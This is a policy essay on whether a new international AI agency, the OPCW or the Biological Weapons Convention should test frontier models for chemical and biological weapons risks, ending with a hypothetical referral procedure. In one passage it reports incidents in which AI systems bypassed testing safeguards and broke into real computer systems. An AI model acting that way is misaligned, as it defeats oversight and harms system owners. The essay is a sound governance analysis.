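In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing for models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in any of these areas. The signatories of the Paris Declaration similarly promised to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models that covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control.

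Neither text spells out the practical case for adding biology to an agency's existing model testing. Much of the difficulty in testing a model is getting access before release, ideally with the safeguards off, and keeping the model secure throughout. An agency that already has this access and security for other tests could add biology with fairly little extra work. A second agency would need its own access, creating another chance for someone to steal the model. The findings also bear on each other, because a model with a lot of dangerous biological knowledge is a much bigger problem if another team has just shown that its safeguards are easy to get round.

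In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil argues that a single global agency is unlikely to deal well with the varied problems AI raises, and that a very broad one would struggle with the competing priorities of a divided UN membership. He would rather have existing UN agencies start their own AI programmes. This is a strong objection to an agency that covers everything from copyright to drones, but a weaker one to an agency that tests for a few catastrophic dangers.

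The argument that a single examination is more efficient has two bigger problems. First, it supports a national regulator at least as well as an international one. Amodei modelled his scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, and the Paris signatories left oversight with "competent national authorities". Second, Amodei's list does not include chemical weapons, so a single examination would not cover them unless someone deliberately added them. A single examination would save on access, but a biologist or chemist would still have to judge whether an answer is dangerous, whichever agency employs them.

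### Whether the agency would lose its purpose

Appeals for international action constantly mention biological catastrophe. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people supported, puts engineered pandemics first in its list of risks. If that danger persuades governments to create an agency, it would be odd to forbid the agency to work on it. No supporter seems to have made exactly this argument, but it follows naturally from how they campaign.

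This is still the weakest part of the case. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability. Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), does not mention chemical or biological weapons. The incidents that prompted it involved AI systems that bypassed testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. An agency could evidently have plenty to do without covering weapons. Under deferral, it could still identify a weapons risk but could not take charge of it.

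The leaders' call still strengthens the supporters' case slightly. Anyone who has to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed" must first decide which capabilities count, and it is hard to imagine a list that leaves out the ability to help with a biological weapon.

### The comparison with the IAEA

Supporters of a direct mandate usually cite the IAEA as proof that inspectors can oversee a dangerous technology. One objection is that AI models are much easier to copy than uranium. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so there may be nothing missing to find. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread was hard to control.

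Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that its development is not, because training an advanced model takes hugely expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. Miles Brundage goes further in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, arguing that the supply of computing power is easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but only one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines for producing them. The agency he proposes would know where the biggest data centres are, inspect them for missing chips and stolen weights, and audit the models inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes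 tracking AI chips to verify limits on training.

These replies work better for some dangers than for others. Watching the ten largest data centres makes sense if the fear is that the world's most powerful model will escape human control. Biological weapons are different because the amount of help that makes someone dangerous does not rise as AI improves. A year or two after the leading model can give that help, the twentieth-best model may be able to as well. Brundage himself expects that inspectors could keep track of the top ten data centres and models but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. Monitoring chips would therefore probably delay biological misuse rather than control it permanently. The delay could be valuable if governments used it to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

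Akash Wasil's critique is political. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024) notes that governments created the IAEA after the bombing of Japan had made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to everyone, while experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause a catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds the same criticism elsewhere in the literature. Belfield thinks it is exaggerated, because the main states largely agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and tests of models can supply evidence where they disagree. Brundage names biological weapons among the things that almost everybody wants to keep out of reach. If Brundage is right, the lack of consensus is less of an obstacle to a mandate for biological risks than to an AI agency in general.

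Wasil's other objection, that powerful states decide what happens after inspectors find a violation, is harder to answer. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA inspected, found a breach and reported it, and sanctions followed. The resulting 2015 deal limited the programme until the United States left it in 2018. After the Syrian government used chemical weapons, the OPCW could suspend Syria's rights, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Brundage, who wrote his article while bombs were falling on Iran despite the IAEA's findings, agrees that an agency would not be enough.

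An AI agency might have an easier time with a careless company than the OPCW had with Syria, since few governments want a chatbot to help their own citizens create a plague. The agency would run into trouble when it wanted to hold back a model that its home government considered a strategic asset.

The case studies by Wasil and colleagues contain other lessons for a direct mandate. Arms control bodies tend to reserve seats for the states with the most advanced industries. The IAEA's board, for example, reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Arms control bodies also give members something in return for accepting inspection, such as the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry. And they have to keep up with new science, which the BWC has struggled to do with synthetic biology.

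Their cases also suggest, though they don't say so, that an AI agency might depend on employees who report what their company is hiding. Outsiders with inside information exposed Iran's programme, and defectors exposed Biopreparat, so inspectors were not the first to find the biggest violation in either case. This makes the Paris Declaration's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers more important than it looks. Brundage gives the example of a company quietly turning off a safety feature that is slowing down research, which inspectors could easily miss. He adds that such a dangerous change might take only hours or minutes, whereas the Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb.

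*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, would reject a direct mandate for any UN body. It argues that nobody can simply copy an existing institution, and that a UN institution should build norms and consensus rather than act as a technical regulator, because the UN has limited ability to oversee the technology. States could address that limit by putting the agency outside the UN or by paying for the skills the UN lacks.

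### Software without laboratories

An AI agency would inspect models and perhaps data centres, but not the laboratories where people make weapons. Its tests could show that a model gives good advice on making weapons, but not that anyone has followed that advice.

Some of the danger may come from accidents that involve neither bad advice nor bad intent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will bring more people into ambitious biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that handle dangerous materials at the margins of the usual safety rules. More people doing this work means more chances for an accident. A model that passes every test for misuse could still add to this risk.

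Heads of AI companies also seem to think that software controls are not enough. Robert Hart of The Verge reported that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft were among those who signed an open letter asking the US Congress for new rules on suppliers outside the AI industry, to close what they called an alarming gap in biosecurity.

Supporters can reply that a mandate over AI-related risks is not meant to cover every stage of making a weapon. Airport security is worth having even though it does not inspect bomb factories. This reply is reasonable, but it means the agency could claim only to reduce the help that attackers get from AI. Somebody else would have to investigate a suspicious laboratory or an unexplained outbreak. The agency would need a working arrangement with those investigators, so even a direct mandate would involve some division of labour.

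### What supporters would have to show

Supporters of a direct mandate need to show that an agency could examine enough of the models that matter before release, including those that developers give away. They also need to explain why national regulators could not do the same job by sharing tests and results. The best available reason is that a model released in one country can harm people in all the others, so a single lax government could undo everyone else's work.

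Because the case is so much weaker for chemistry, a supporter could reasonably ask for a direct mandate over biological risks alone.

The hardest claim to establish is that the agency that tests a model should also have the final say on whether the results amount to a weapons danger. Most of the arguments above are about access to developers, and they would apply equally if the agency ran the tests and weapons specialists elsewhere judged the results. Speed is probably the best reason to keep both jobs together. A company may be days from a release when a worrying result comes in, and the BWC's members, who decide by consensus, are unlikely to respond in time.

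## The case for deferring to the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention

A state that used AI to make a biological or chemical weapon would already be breaking a treaty. Both conventions define a weapon by its purpose, so the bans apply whether the designer used a language model, a textbook or trial and error. BWC members have repeatedly confirmed at review conferences that the ban covers new scientific developments. Supporters of deferral can therefore argue that the prohibition has no gap for an AI agency to fill.

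They can also point to the treaties' wide membership. Almost every state belongs to the BWC, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the CWC. The United States and China, where companies build the most capable AI models, belong to both. No AI body has nearly as many members. The United States is not in the World AI Cooperation Organization, and only nine governments endorsed the Paris Declaration. A new agency might need decades to match the treaties' membership, and until then it would have no authority over the states that stayed out.

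States have relied on an existing treaty to cover a new technology before. Scientists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, around the time the BWC opened for signature. Governments treated genetic engineering as a new way to violate the existing ban on biological weapons, and did not create a separate agency to deal with the risk. However, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme later used genetic engineering while the country was a member of the BWC, which prohibited this, but nobody was checking whether members complied.

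The chemical treaty is a more encouraging example. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, OPCW members agreed to add the Novichok family of nerve agents to the strictest schedule. They used the CWC's short procedure for changing its technical annexes, which is much easier than amending the treaty itself. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is fast for arms control, though AI companies release several generations of models in the same time.

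### Lewis's argument that AI is not a weapon

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), made the most direct argument for this position in August 2026. American researchers had just used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli, which prompted calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. In CEPA's online journal, Lewis called such an agreement premature. He argued that AI is not a weapon. It can improve existing weapons and may create new ones, but he thought governments could best deal with that by amending existing non-proliferation agreements. In his view, they may never need an agreement specifically about AI.

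Much of his case is political. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis made a generation of arms agreements possible because Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and feared nuclear war. He sees no similar shared fear of AI. China has expressed concern about AI weapons but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and Russia's thinking is unclear. He also expects each additional participant to make agreement harder, so he would not start at the United Nations or let company executives negotiate as equals with governments.

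Lewis considers two possible forms of agreement. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States could promise not to pursue research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons, which he thinks unlikely at present. Alternatively, governments could agree on technical thresholds, like the limits on range and payload in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control arrangement. He doubts that anyone understands AI well enough yet to write thresholds that would last. His doubt is a good argument against rushing into a direct mandate, since an agency that tests models has to know which results are too dangerous. But it applies equally to amending a weapons treaty to include specific provisions on AI.

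His history is less convincing. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out Japan's use of plague against Chinese cities in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used a chemical weapon. Many specialists would also dispute that biological weapons are easy to make. These errors don't undermine his preference for existing treaties, but they make the threat look smaller than it may be.

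A bigger difficulty is that amending the BWC runs into the obstacles he describes. If more participants make agreement less likely, it would be especially hard to reach in a treaty with 189 members that decides by consensus. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of members have accepted it, but it binds only those that accept it. An amendment on AI could therefore leave members under two different sets of rules. They could avoid this by agreeing on a shared interpretation at a review conference, for instance that a government's duty to prevent weapons-making on its territory includes supervising AI developers, but they would still need consensus.

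### What BWC members are negotiating

On the biological side, deferral would hand the task to a treaty that its members are trying to rebuild. In 2022 they created a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the BWC, possibly including legally binding ones, in seven areas. They gave it 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and told it to work by consensus. In October 2025 the chair circulated the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), with these main recommendations:

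| Area | Main recommendations in the draft |
|---|---|
| Peaceful cooperation (Article X) | A new cooperation mechanism; international networks for laboratories and for biosecurity education |
| Science and technology | Voluntary codes of conduct and forecasting; a new advisory mechanism |
| Confidence-building and transparency | Training for members that struggle to file annual reports; a review of what the reports should cover |
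| Compliance and verification | Another working group to develop measures |
| National implementation | Updated national laws and a contact point in each country |
| Help for a member under threat (Article VII) | A database of available assistance; exercises; guidelines for requesting help |
| Organisation and money | Three more staff for the support unit, making seven; a five-year budget; further study of a permanent organisation |

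The science recommendations refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI. The phrase can include AI, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on it. In one passage, members are expected to develop national measures against the misuse of biology that such technologies make possible. A government could read that as a reason to regulate AI developers, or could ignore it.

The compliance recommendations would have members set up a group, open to all of them, to work out what verification might involve, but would not introduce inspections. The group would consider site visits, compulsory declarations and rapid investigations of suspected violations. It would also consider whether the treaty needs its own organisation, which might become a biological counterpart to the OPCW. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, which members expect to hold in 2032, unless they called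 a special conference sooner.

### The proposed science and technology mechanism

The part of the package most relevant to AI is a permanent mechanism to follow scientific developments and advise members about them. It would have a Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of experts, who would serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Members could also set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. The Review Group would report every year, and each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

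Delegations agreed on the funding in February 2026 (CBW Events, 2026). Members' compulsory dues would pay for the experts on the Reporting Committee, while a mix of dues and donations could pay for the temporary groups. This matters because a panel funded entirely by donations would depend on a few rich governments. But in August, according to a transcript published by the UN, the chair read out draft text under which the review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate. If members made that decision by consensus, as they make most others, one government could end the mechanism.

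A temporary group on AI could be useful. Many BWC delegations consist of one person, who can hardly be expected to judge whether a new biodesign tool is dangerous. A group of experts could explain what the tool does, who can get it and how much laboratory skill someone would still need. But the mechanism would only give advice. As described so far, it would have no authority to examine unreleased models or ask companies to change them.

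AI companies already give BWC members some of this information voluntarily. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the August 2026 session lists a briefing by people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They were to explain what current AI systems can and cannot do in areas relevant to biological risk, and what the evidence does not yet support. It is encouraging that American and Chinese developers would do this together. The 45-minute briefing was scheduled before the day's negotiations, and a Geneva research institute organised it rather than the treaty's members.

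### What the August 2026 session settled

By the end of the December 2025 session, delegations had agreed on about half of the draft report (CBW Events, 2025). Progress in February was slow. *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the Russian delegation called the discussion only a "first reading" of the text, a characterization that the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected. By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, counting text they had accepted only in informal talks.

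That figure is less reassuring than it seems. Delegations accept each paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole report. If the report fails, they don't have to stand by the paragraphs they accepted. The remaining text also contains disputes that delegations postponed because they were difficult.

The August session began badly. Delegations reopened paragraphs that they had accepted informally, starting with the first one, and Meyer asked what the point of sending people to informal talks was. He moved most of the work into small, closed groups. This went better, although some smaller delegations told CBW Events that they did not have enough people to follow everything.

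By the end of the week, delegations had provisionally agreed on the whole section on confidence-building measures, after Iran and the United States had asked for more time. They had also settled the science mechanism's reporting schedule, the rules for its temporary groups and a way to fill vacancies on its expert committee. They had accepted almost all of the list of subjects for the future verification group. Governments have argued about verification for decades, so even this much agreement on a list of subjects is progress.

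Several disputes remained:

- Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporters want to keep the decision to themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these transfer controls as still deeply contested. A government that restricted exports of a biodesign tool would presumably face the same complaint.
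- The United States questioned wording on whether verification measures could be legally binding.
- The United States also objected to letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute either if the EU could not.
- Meyer postponed the questions of how far the new bodies should work by consensus and what powers the annual meeting of members should have.

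If the new bodies can act only by consensus, one member might be able to delay a warning about a new kind of AI model.

Outside accounts of BWC talks often blame Russia and Iran for the lack of progress, and CBW Events names both as having raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums, including the BWC. But in August the United States was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on wording about geographical and gender balance among the experts, and no other delegation spoke in support of its position on donors. A plan to defer to the BWC therefore has to overcome objections from the United States, the country with the most to contribute on AI.

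### The final session and the 2027 Review Conference

The Working Group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish negotiating the report. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it" and urged them to reach consensus that week. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* also reported his appeal to give the new mechanisms enough people and money. The annual meeting of members, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, was to choose the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

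Agreement in December would not create anything by itself, because the Working Group can only recommend and the Review Conference has to decide. In August, Meyer suggested that the group look for ways to put parts of the package into effect at the 2027 conference, so that members would not start a process there and wait until 2032 to act on it. NTI adds that new mechanisms will matter only if members supply the resources, expertise and political support to use them.

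Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the conference that created the Working Group, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Members would not repeat the exercise, he said, so they would be back where they were in 2021. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, also doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of alleged attacks and scientific advice for them. Unlike the BWC, it includes no promise to share peaceful biology, which would remove one source of argument but also a reason for developing countries to take part.

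### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump seemed to offer a way round this long negotiation when he promised an AI verification system for the BWC "that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explained why the promise surprised people who follow the treaty. The United States had refused to support a verification proposal in 2001 and had been lukewarm about legally binding verification ever since. Russia called the idea "brilliant", despite its years of false claims about American and Ukrainian laboratories. Fluegel advised diplomats to worry less about the technical details and use the opportunity to draw the United States back into the treaty's work. He noted that nothing further had happened in the weeks after the speech.

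The follow-up has been modest. During the August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event on AI tools for the BWC. The UNODA programme promised a discussion of near-term, practical uses, with others to come once AI models were more mature and better data were available. The event's title referred to "implementation", a much less ambitious word than the "enforce" in Trump's speech. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that the administration was reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts. Meanwhile, American delegates raised questions in the negotiations about legally binding verification. It is hard to see how a government could enforce a treaty while resisting binding rules for verifying compliance.

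Analysts' doubts are mostly about the procedures that have to surround the software. In a verification regime, states must agree on what information they will provide, who will examine it and what happens when something looks wrong. AI can help examine the information. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how it could flag a sudden change in a country's purchases of equipment for work on dangerous diseases, or a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. Every step after the flag depends on governments having agreed to it. The country concerned would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing, and if doubts remained, other members could ask for formal consultations.

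The data would also be patchy. Most annual reports are restricted, so a system that used public information would have the most data on countries that already publish a lot. It might repeatedly flag open, wealthy states and miss a closed one with a real weapons programme. A government could plant false information to mislead it. Running the system would also be delicate if the software were American and the suspect were one of America's rivals.

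In biology, the equipment and methods used to develop a medicine can also be used to make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which is happening. Fluegel describes this difficulty as central to experts' pessimism, and better software would not remove it. Lewis recalls that the United States once bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. An AI system that worked only remotely could raise many more such suspicions, with no inspectors to find out which were true.

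The Georgetown Security Studies Review article suggests a sensible first step, a voluntary one-year trial using public information and the reports that members already file. Its organisers could judge the trial by whether the reports became more complete and whether members answered questions about them. The proposed verification group might be well placed to run it. If the trial worked, the BWC would have better information about its members, but still no regime for acting on it. The trial also would not assess whether a new chatbot could help a terrorist.

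### Deferring to a body without powers

Critics of deferral object that if an AI agency leaves biological risks to the BWC, and the BWC has nobody to take them up, no international body will do the work. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, makes a similar complaint about the treaty as a whole, which has no independent inspectors. The UN Secretary-General's separate mechanism for investigating alleged attacks is also under pressure. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres for a review that could improve or weaken the mechanism, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

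The extra staff proposed in the Working Group's draft would not solve this problem. The three new posts are meant to support the two new mechanisms and the other recommendations, and the support unit's tasks described in the draft do not include examining AI models.

Supporters of deferral can reply that an AI agency does not exist yet, so it has no powers either. States would have to create new powers in both cases, and many of the same governments would negotiate them. A government that refuses foreign inspections of its biotechnology companies may well refuse them for its AI companies too. Strengthening the BWC would at least build on a ban that nearly every state has accepted. In the meantime, governments could act on their existing duty under Article IV by requiring AI developers to test for weapons risks.

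This reply has merit, but the arguments that have stalled the BWC are largely about laboratories, exports and aid. Testing a chatbot before release raises few of them, and only a handful of countries have companies that build the leading models. Those countries could start an AI agency among themselves, whereas at the BWC a member with no AI industry can block a decision. Lewis's preference for small negotiations supports the critics, even though he opposes a new agreement. Article IV is not a complete answer either, because no one at the BWC checks whether governments comply with it.

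Deferring to the BWC on biological weapons would be easier to defend if it began only after the BWC's science mechanism was working and had people who understood AI models. Until then, national regulators would have to test the models, or the AI agency could do it temporarily. That temporary arrangement could become permanent if the BWC's members never agree on its replacement.

The objection is much weaker for chemical weapons. The OPCW already has inspectors, a large budget and a tested way of updating its lists, so deferring to it would mean extending an organisation that works. Its members would still have to decide how it should deal with AI companies that handle no chemicals. A government could reasonably support deferral for chemistry now and wait for the outcome of the 2027 Review Conference before deciding about biology.

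## The case for dividing the work

Deferring to the treaty bodies would leave a gap, because neither tests AI models. Under a divided mandate, the AI agency would test models, while the treaty bodies would define what counts as weapons-relevant and deal with suspected breaches. The OPCW's scientific advisers urged its Secretariat in March 2026 to hire data scientists and software engineers, so the OPCW probably could not test an advanced model by itself today. A new AI agency would have the engineers but no authority to interpret either weapons treaty.

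The work also divides fairly naturally into running tests and judging what the results mean. NTI, an American non-profit, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI have set up an international group of testers. One of the group's tasks is to separate what a test establishes about a model's capabilities from what it implies about biological risk.

The work can't be divided completely, though, because whoever designs the test needs knowledge of weapons to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. Treaty experts would therefore have to be involved before the test as well as after it.

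### Who proposes it

In their footnote, Ho and colleagues treat the weapons treaties as a separate layer of rules, which is an early version of the case for dividing the work. Two later reports each add another part of that case.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which covers AI models that developers release for download, suggests that the OPCW and the UN BioRisk Working Group could develop common benchmarks for evaluating models. They could also pool experts and emergency funding, and publish guidance to help national agencies keep their safeguards up to date. This would let weapons specialists set the benchmarks, but the proposal doesn't include an international AI agency to apply them.

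The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN platform, closer to an agency, that could set standards and oversee how states carry them out. Experts would discuss routine risks, and senior officials would discuss the gravest ones. The relevant professional organisations would be "fully engaged" on risks confined to one sector. The OPCW would presumably be one of these organisations, but the report mentions the two weapons treaties only as experience to learn from.

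No published work seems to explain how the bodies would cooperate, how a test result would get from one to the other, or who would settle a disagreement. The three designs and the referral procedure described here are reconstructions.

### Three ways to cooperate

| | Cooperation agreement | Joint technical unit | Seconded experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the weapons experts | The treaty body | Both bodies, from a shared budget | The treaty body, which lends them to the AI agency |
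| Who reads the model's answers | Agency staff; the treaty body gets a summary | Everyone in the unit | Agency staff and the seconded experts |
| Who signs the finding | Each body separately | The unit | The AI agency |
| Time to a first opinion (a guess) | Weeks | Days | Days |
| What states must approve | The agreement | The agreement, a budget, staff rules and premises | The agreement and a few posts |

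A cooperation agreement between the two secretariats is the most conventional design. The OPCW has had one with the United Nations for more than two decades, and the two organizations have run joint missions. The weakness of this design here is that an OPCW chemist would be judging the AI agency's summary of the model's answers without having read them, and would have to send questions back and forth while a company waited to release its product. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that policies may be too slow for the pace of AI development if they depend on people to notice a risk and step in.

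A joint unit would bring everyone together, but it would also create security risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that weapons-related tests involve national security information that could leak to the partners. It adds that a participant could plant a hidden weakness in infrastructure the partners build together. A unit with two parent organisations would also have two governing boards, and either could delay its budget.

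Secondment lets weapons experts read the model's answers without the separate budget and premises of a joint unit. But it threatens their independence, because the agency's director would sign the finding and a seconded chemist who disagreed might have nobody to tell. The OPCW might also have few people to spare. In October 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reported that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, which puts more pressure on everyone else who does that work.

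For chemistry, the most practical choice is probably to second a few experts under a written agreement that lets them send a dissenting opinion directly to the OPCW's Director-General. A joint unit would be worth setting up only if referrals became frequent.

### A chemical referral from start to finish

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that a verification regime for AI has to specify what it attests, what triggers closer scrutiny and how the response escalates. It applies these questions to an agency on the IAEA model, but they apply just as well to two bodies sharing the work.

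Suppose states have created an AI agency and the OPCW has lent it two chemists. A company in Country A submits a new general-purpose model for testing before release.

The agency and the OPCW agreed on the threshold a year earlier. OPCW experts chose the kinds of task that matter, agency staff designed the test, and both governing boards approved it. This would be a big change, because at present each company sets its own threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, a model that gives people with modest skills or resources serious help towards a weapon, but they measure it differently:

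- OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays put as other models improve.
- Google DeepMind asks whether the help would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- Anthropic asks whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. In April 2026 the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold.

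If an agency used the best model already on the market as its baseline, each new model might seem to add only a little help, even as the total help available kept growing.

Differences between companies' safety policies can also lead to different treatment of similar models. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts. The model crossed OpenAI's cyber threshold, and the company added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety policy had no cyber threshold.

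The OPCW would probably set a lower threshold than the companies, whose thresholds are for catastrophes. California's AI safety law likewise defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. But the CWC forbids even a chemical weapon meant for a single victim. To restrict every model that could help with such a weapon, the agency might have to restrict almost all models.

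In the invented case, the bodies deal with this by setting separate tests for notification and restriction. The agency must notify the OPCW if a model at least doubles the success rate of people with basic scientific training. It recommends restrictions only if the chemists also conclude that the gain would carry over to a real weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

For the test, the agency gives 40 volunteers the model with its safeguards off and another 40 only a search engine. All of them attempt a harmless task that requires planning similar to that of weapons work. Researchers often use such stand-ins because studying real weapons work might itself violate a treaty or a national security law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Eighteen volunteers succeed with the model and six without it, so the success rate is three times as high with the model.

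That day the agency informs the company, Country A's AI regulator and the OPCW's Director-General. It also informs Country A's National Authority, the office that every CWC member must designate as its contact point for the treaty. It does not tell other governments yet, because an unreleased model is dangerous abroad only if someone steals it, and telling 193 governments about it would mostly help thieves. The World Internet Conference recommends cross-border reporting on high-risk models and cites the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a precedent, but a nuclear accident differs because it can send radiation across a border within hours. If the company had already published the weights, the agency should warn everyone immediately.

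The notice to the OPCW contains the success rates, the test method, the type of task and the company's plans for access. The model's answers stay in a secure room at the agency, where the two seconded chemists read them. The bodies could base the notice on an existing reporting standard such as STREAM, which *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used to examine what three developers included in or omitted from their public reports. With a standard form, the chemists would notice a missing item quickly.

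Only Country A's regulator can restrict the model. The OPCW has no power over a software company, and in this case the agency can only recommend. The regulator tells the company to hold the release for 30 days. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also pairs an international agency with national regulators.

The two bodies then disagree. The agency's director wants restrictions, but the chemists think the stand-in task was easier than the real one, and one of them points out that each group had only 40 people. With groups that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.3 times to nearly 7 times, so the true figure might be less than double. The agreement requires the two bodies to design a second, larger test together within the 30 days. If they still disagree, each gives the regulator a written opinion and the regulator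 decides.

Letting the more cautious body win would be simpler, but it would allow one official, perhaps under pressure from a government whose companies compete with Country A's, to keep a rival's product off the market indefinitely. If the chemists are instead alarmed by a model that scored below the threshold, the agreement should let the OPCW's Director-General ask for a new test.

The second test confirms that the model at least doubles the success rate, and the chemists now accept that some of the gain would carry over. After the company adds safeguards, volunteers in a further test do little better with the model than with a search engine. The regulator lets the company offer the model through its own website, where the company can watch for misuse, but does not let it publish the weights.

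So far nobody has accused Country A of anything. A capable model is not a chemical weapon, and the agency can discuss it with the regulator as a safety matter. Suppose the company's records later contain signs that a customer in Country B is using the model to plan an attack. Country A's police would contact their counterparts in Country B first. If Country B's government seemed to be involved, another CWC member could ask the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain an explanation. The Council would have to pass on the request within 24 hours, and Country B would have ten days to reply. Only a member of the treaty can start this procedure, so the AI agency would have to find a government willing to act on its evidence.

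The arrangement also does not force Country A to act on what it is told. If its government wanted the model on sale regardless of the risk, the agency could inform its members and the OPCW's Executive Council could discuss the matter. It is an open legal question whether releasing a model can violate a state's duty to prevent chemical weapons on its territory.

### The same referral in biology

If the worrying result concerned a biological task, the arrangement would fail almost from the beginning.

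No standing body could approve the threshold on behalf of the BWC's members. They would have to approve it themselves by consensus, probably at a review conference, and then wait about five years for the next regular chance to revise it.

The agency would also have no suitable body to warn about a biological weapons risk. It could write to the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, but evaluating AI models is not part of the Unit's job. The BWC has nothing comparable to the CWC's detailed annex on protecting confidential information, so the Unit would have to either withhold the warning or circulate it to members without strong rules on secrecy.

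Other institutions cover parts of the problem. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) describes a biological weapons regime with separate functions, such as laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting, supported by various legal instruments. Export control officials might want to hear about a biodesign tool, and health officials about a laboratory. None of these institutions is responsible for deciding, on behalf of the treaty's members, whether a test result is relevant to weapons.

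A suspected breach would be slightly easier to address, since any BWC member can request consultations. Russia did so in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, but the meeting ended without agreement on whether the United States and Ukraine had answered its questions.

The most serious consequence is that, in biology, the AI agency would have to judge its own test results, with no second body to disagree, and its judgement would be final. States could therefore agree to a divided mandate and end up with a direct one, without the safeguards they would have insisted on if they had chosen it openly.

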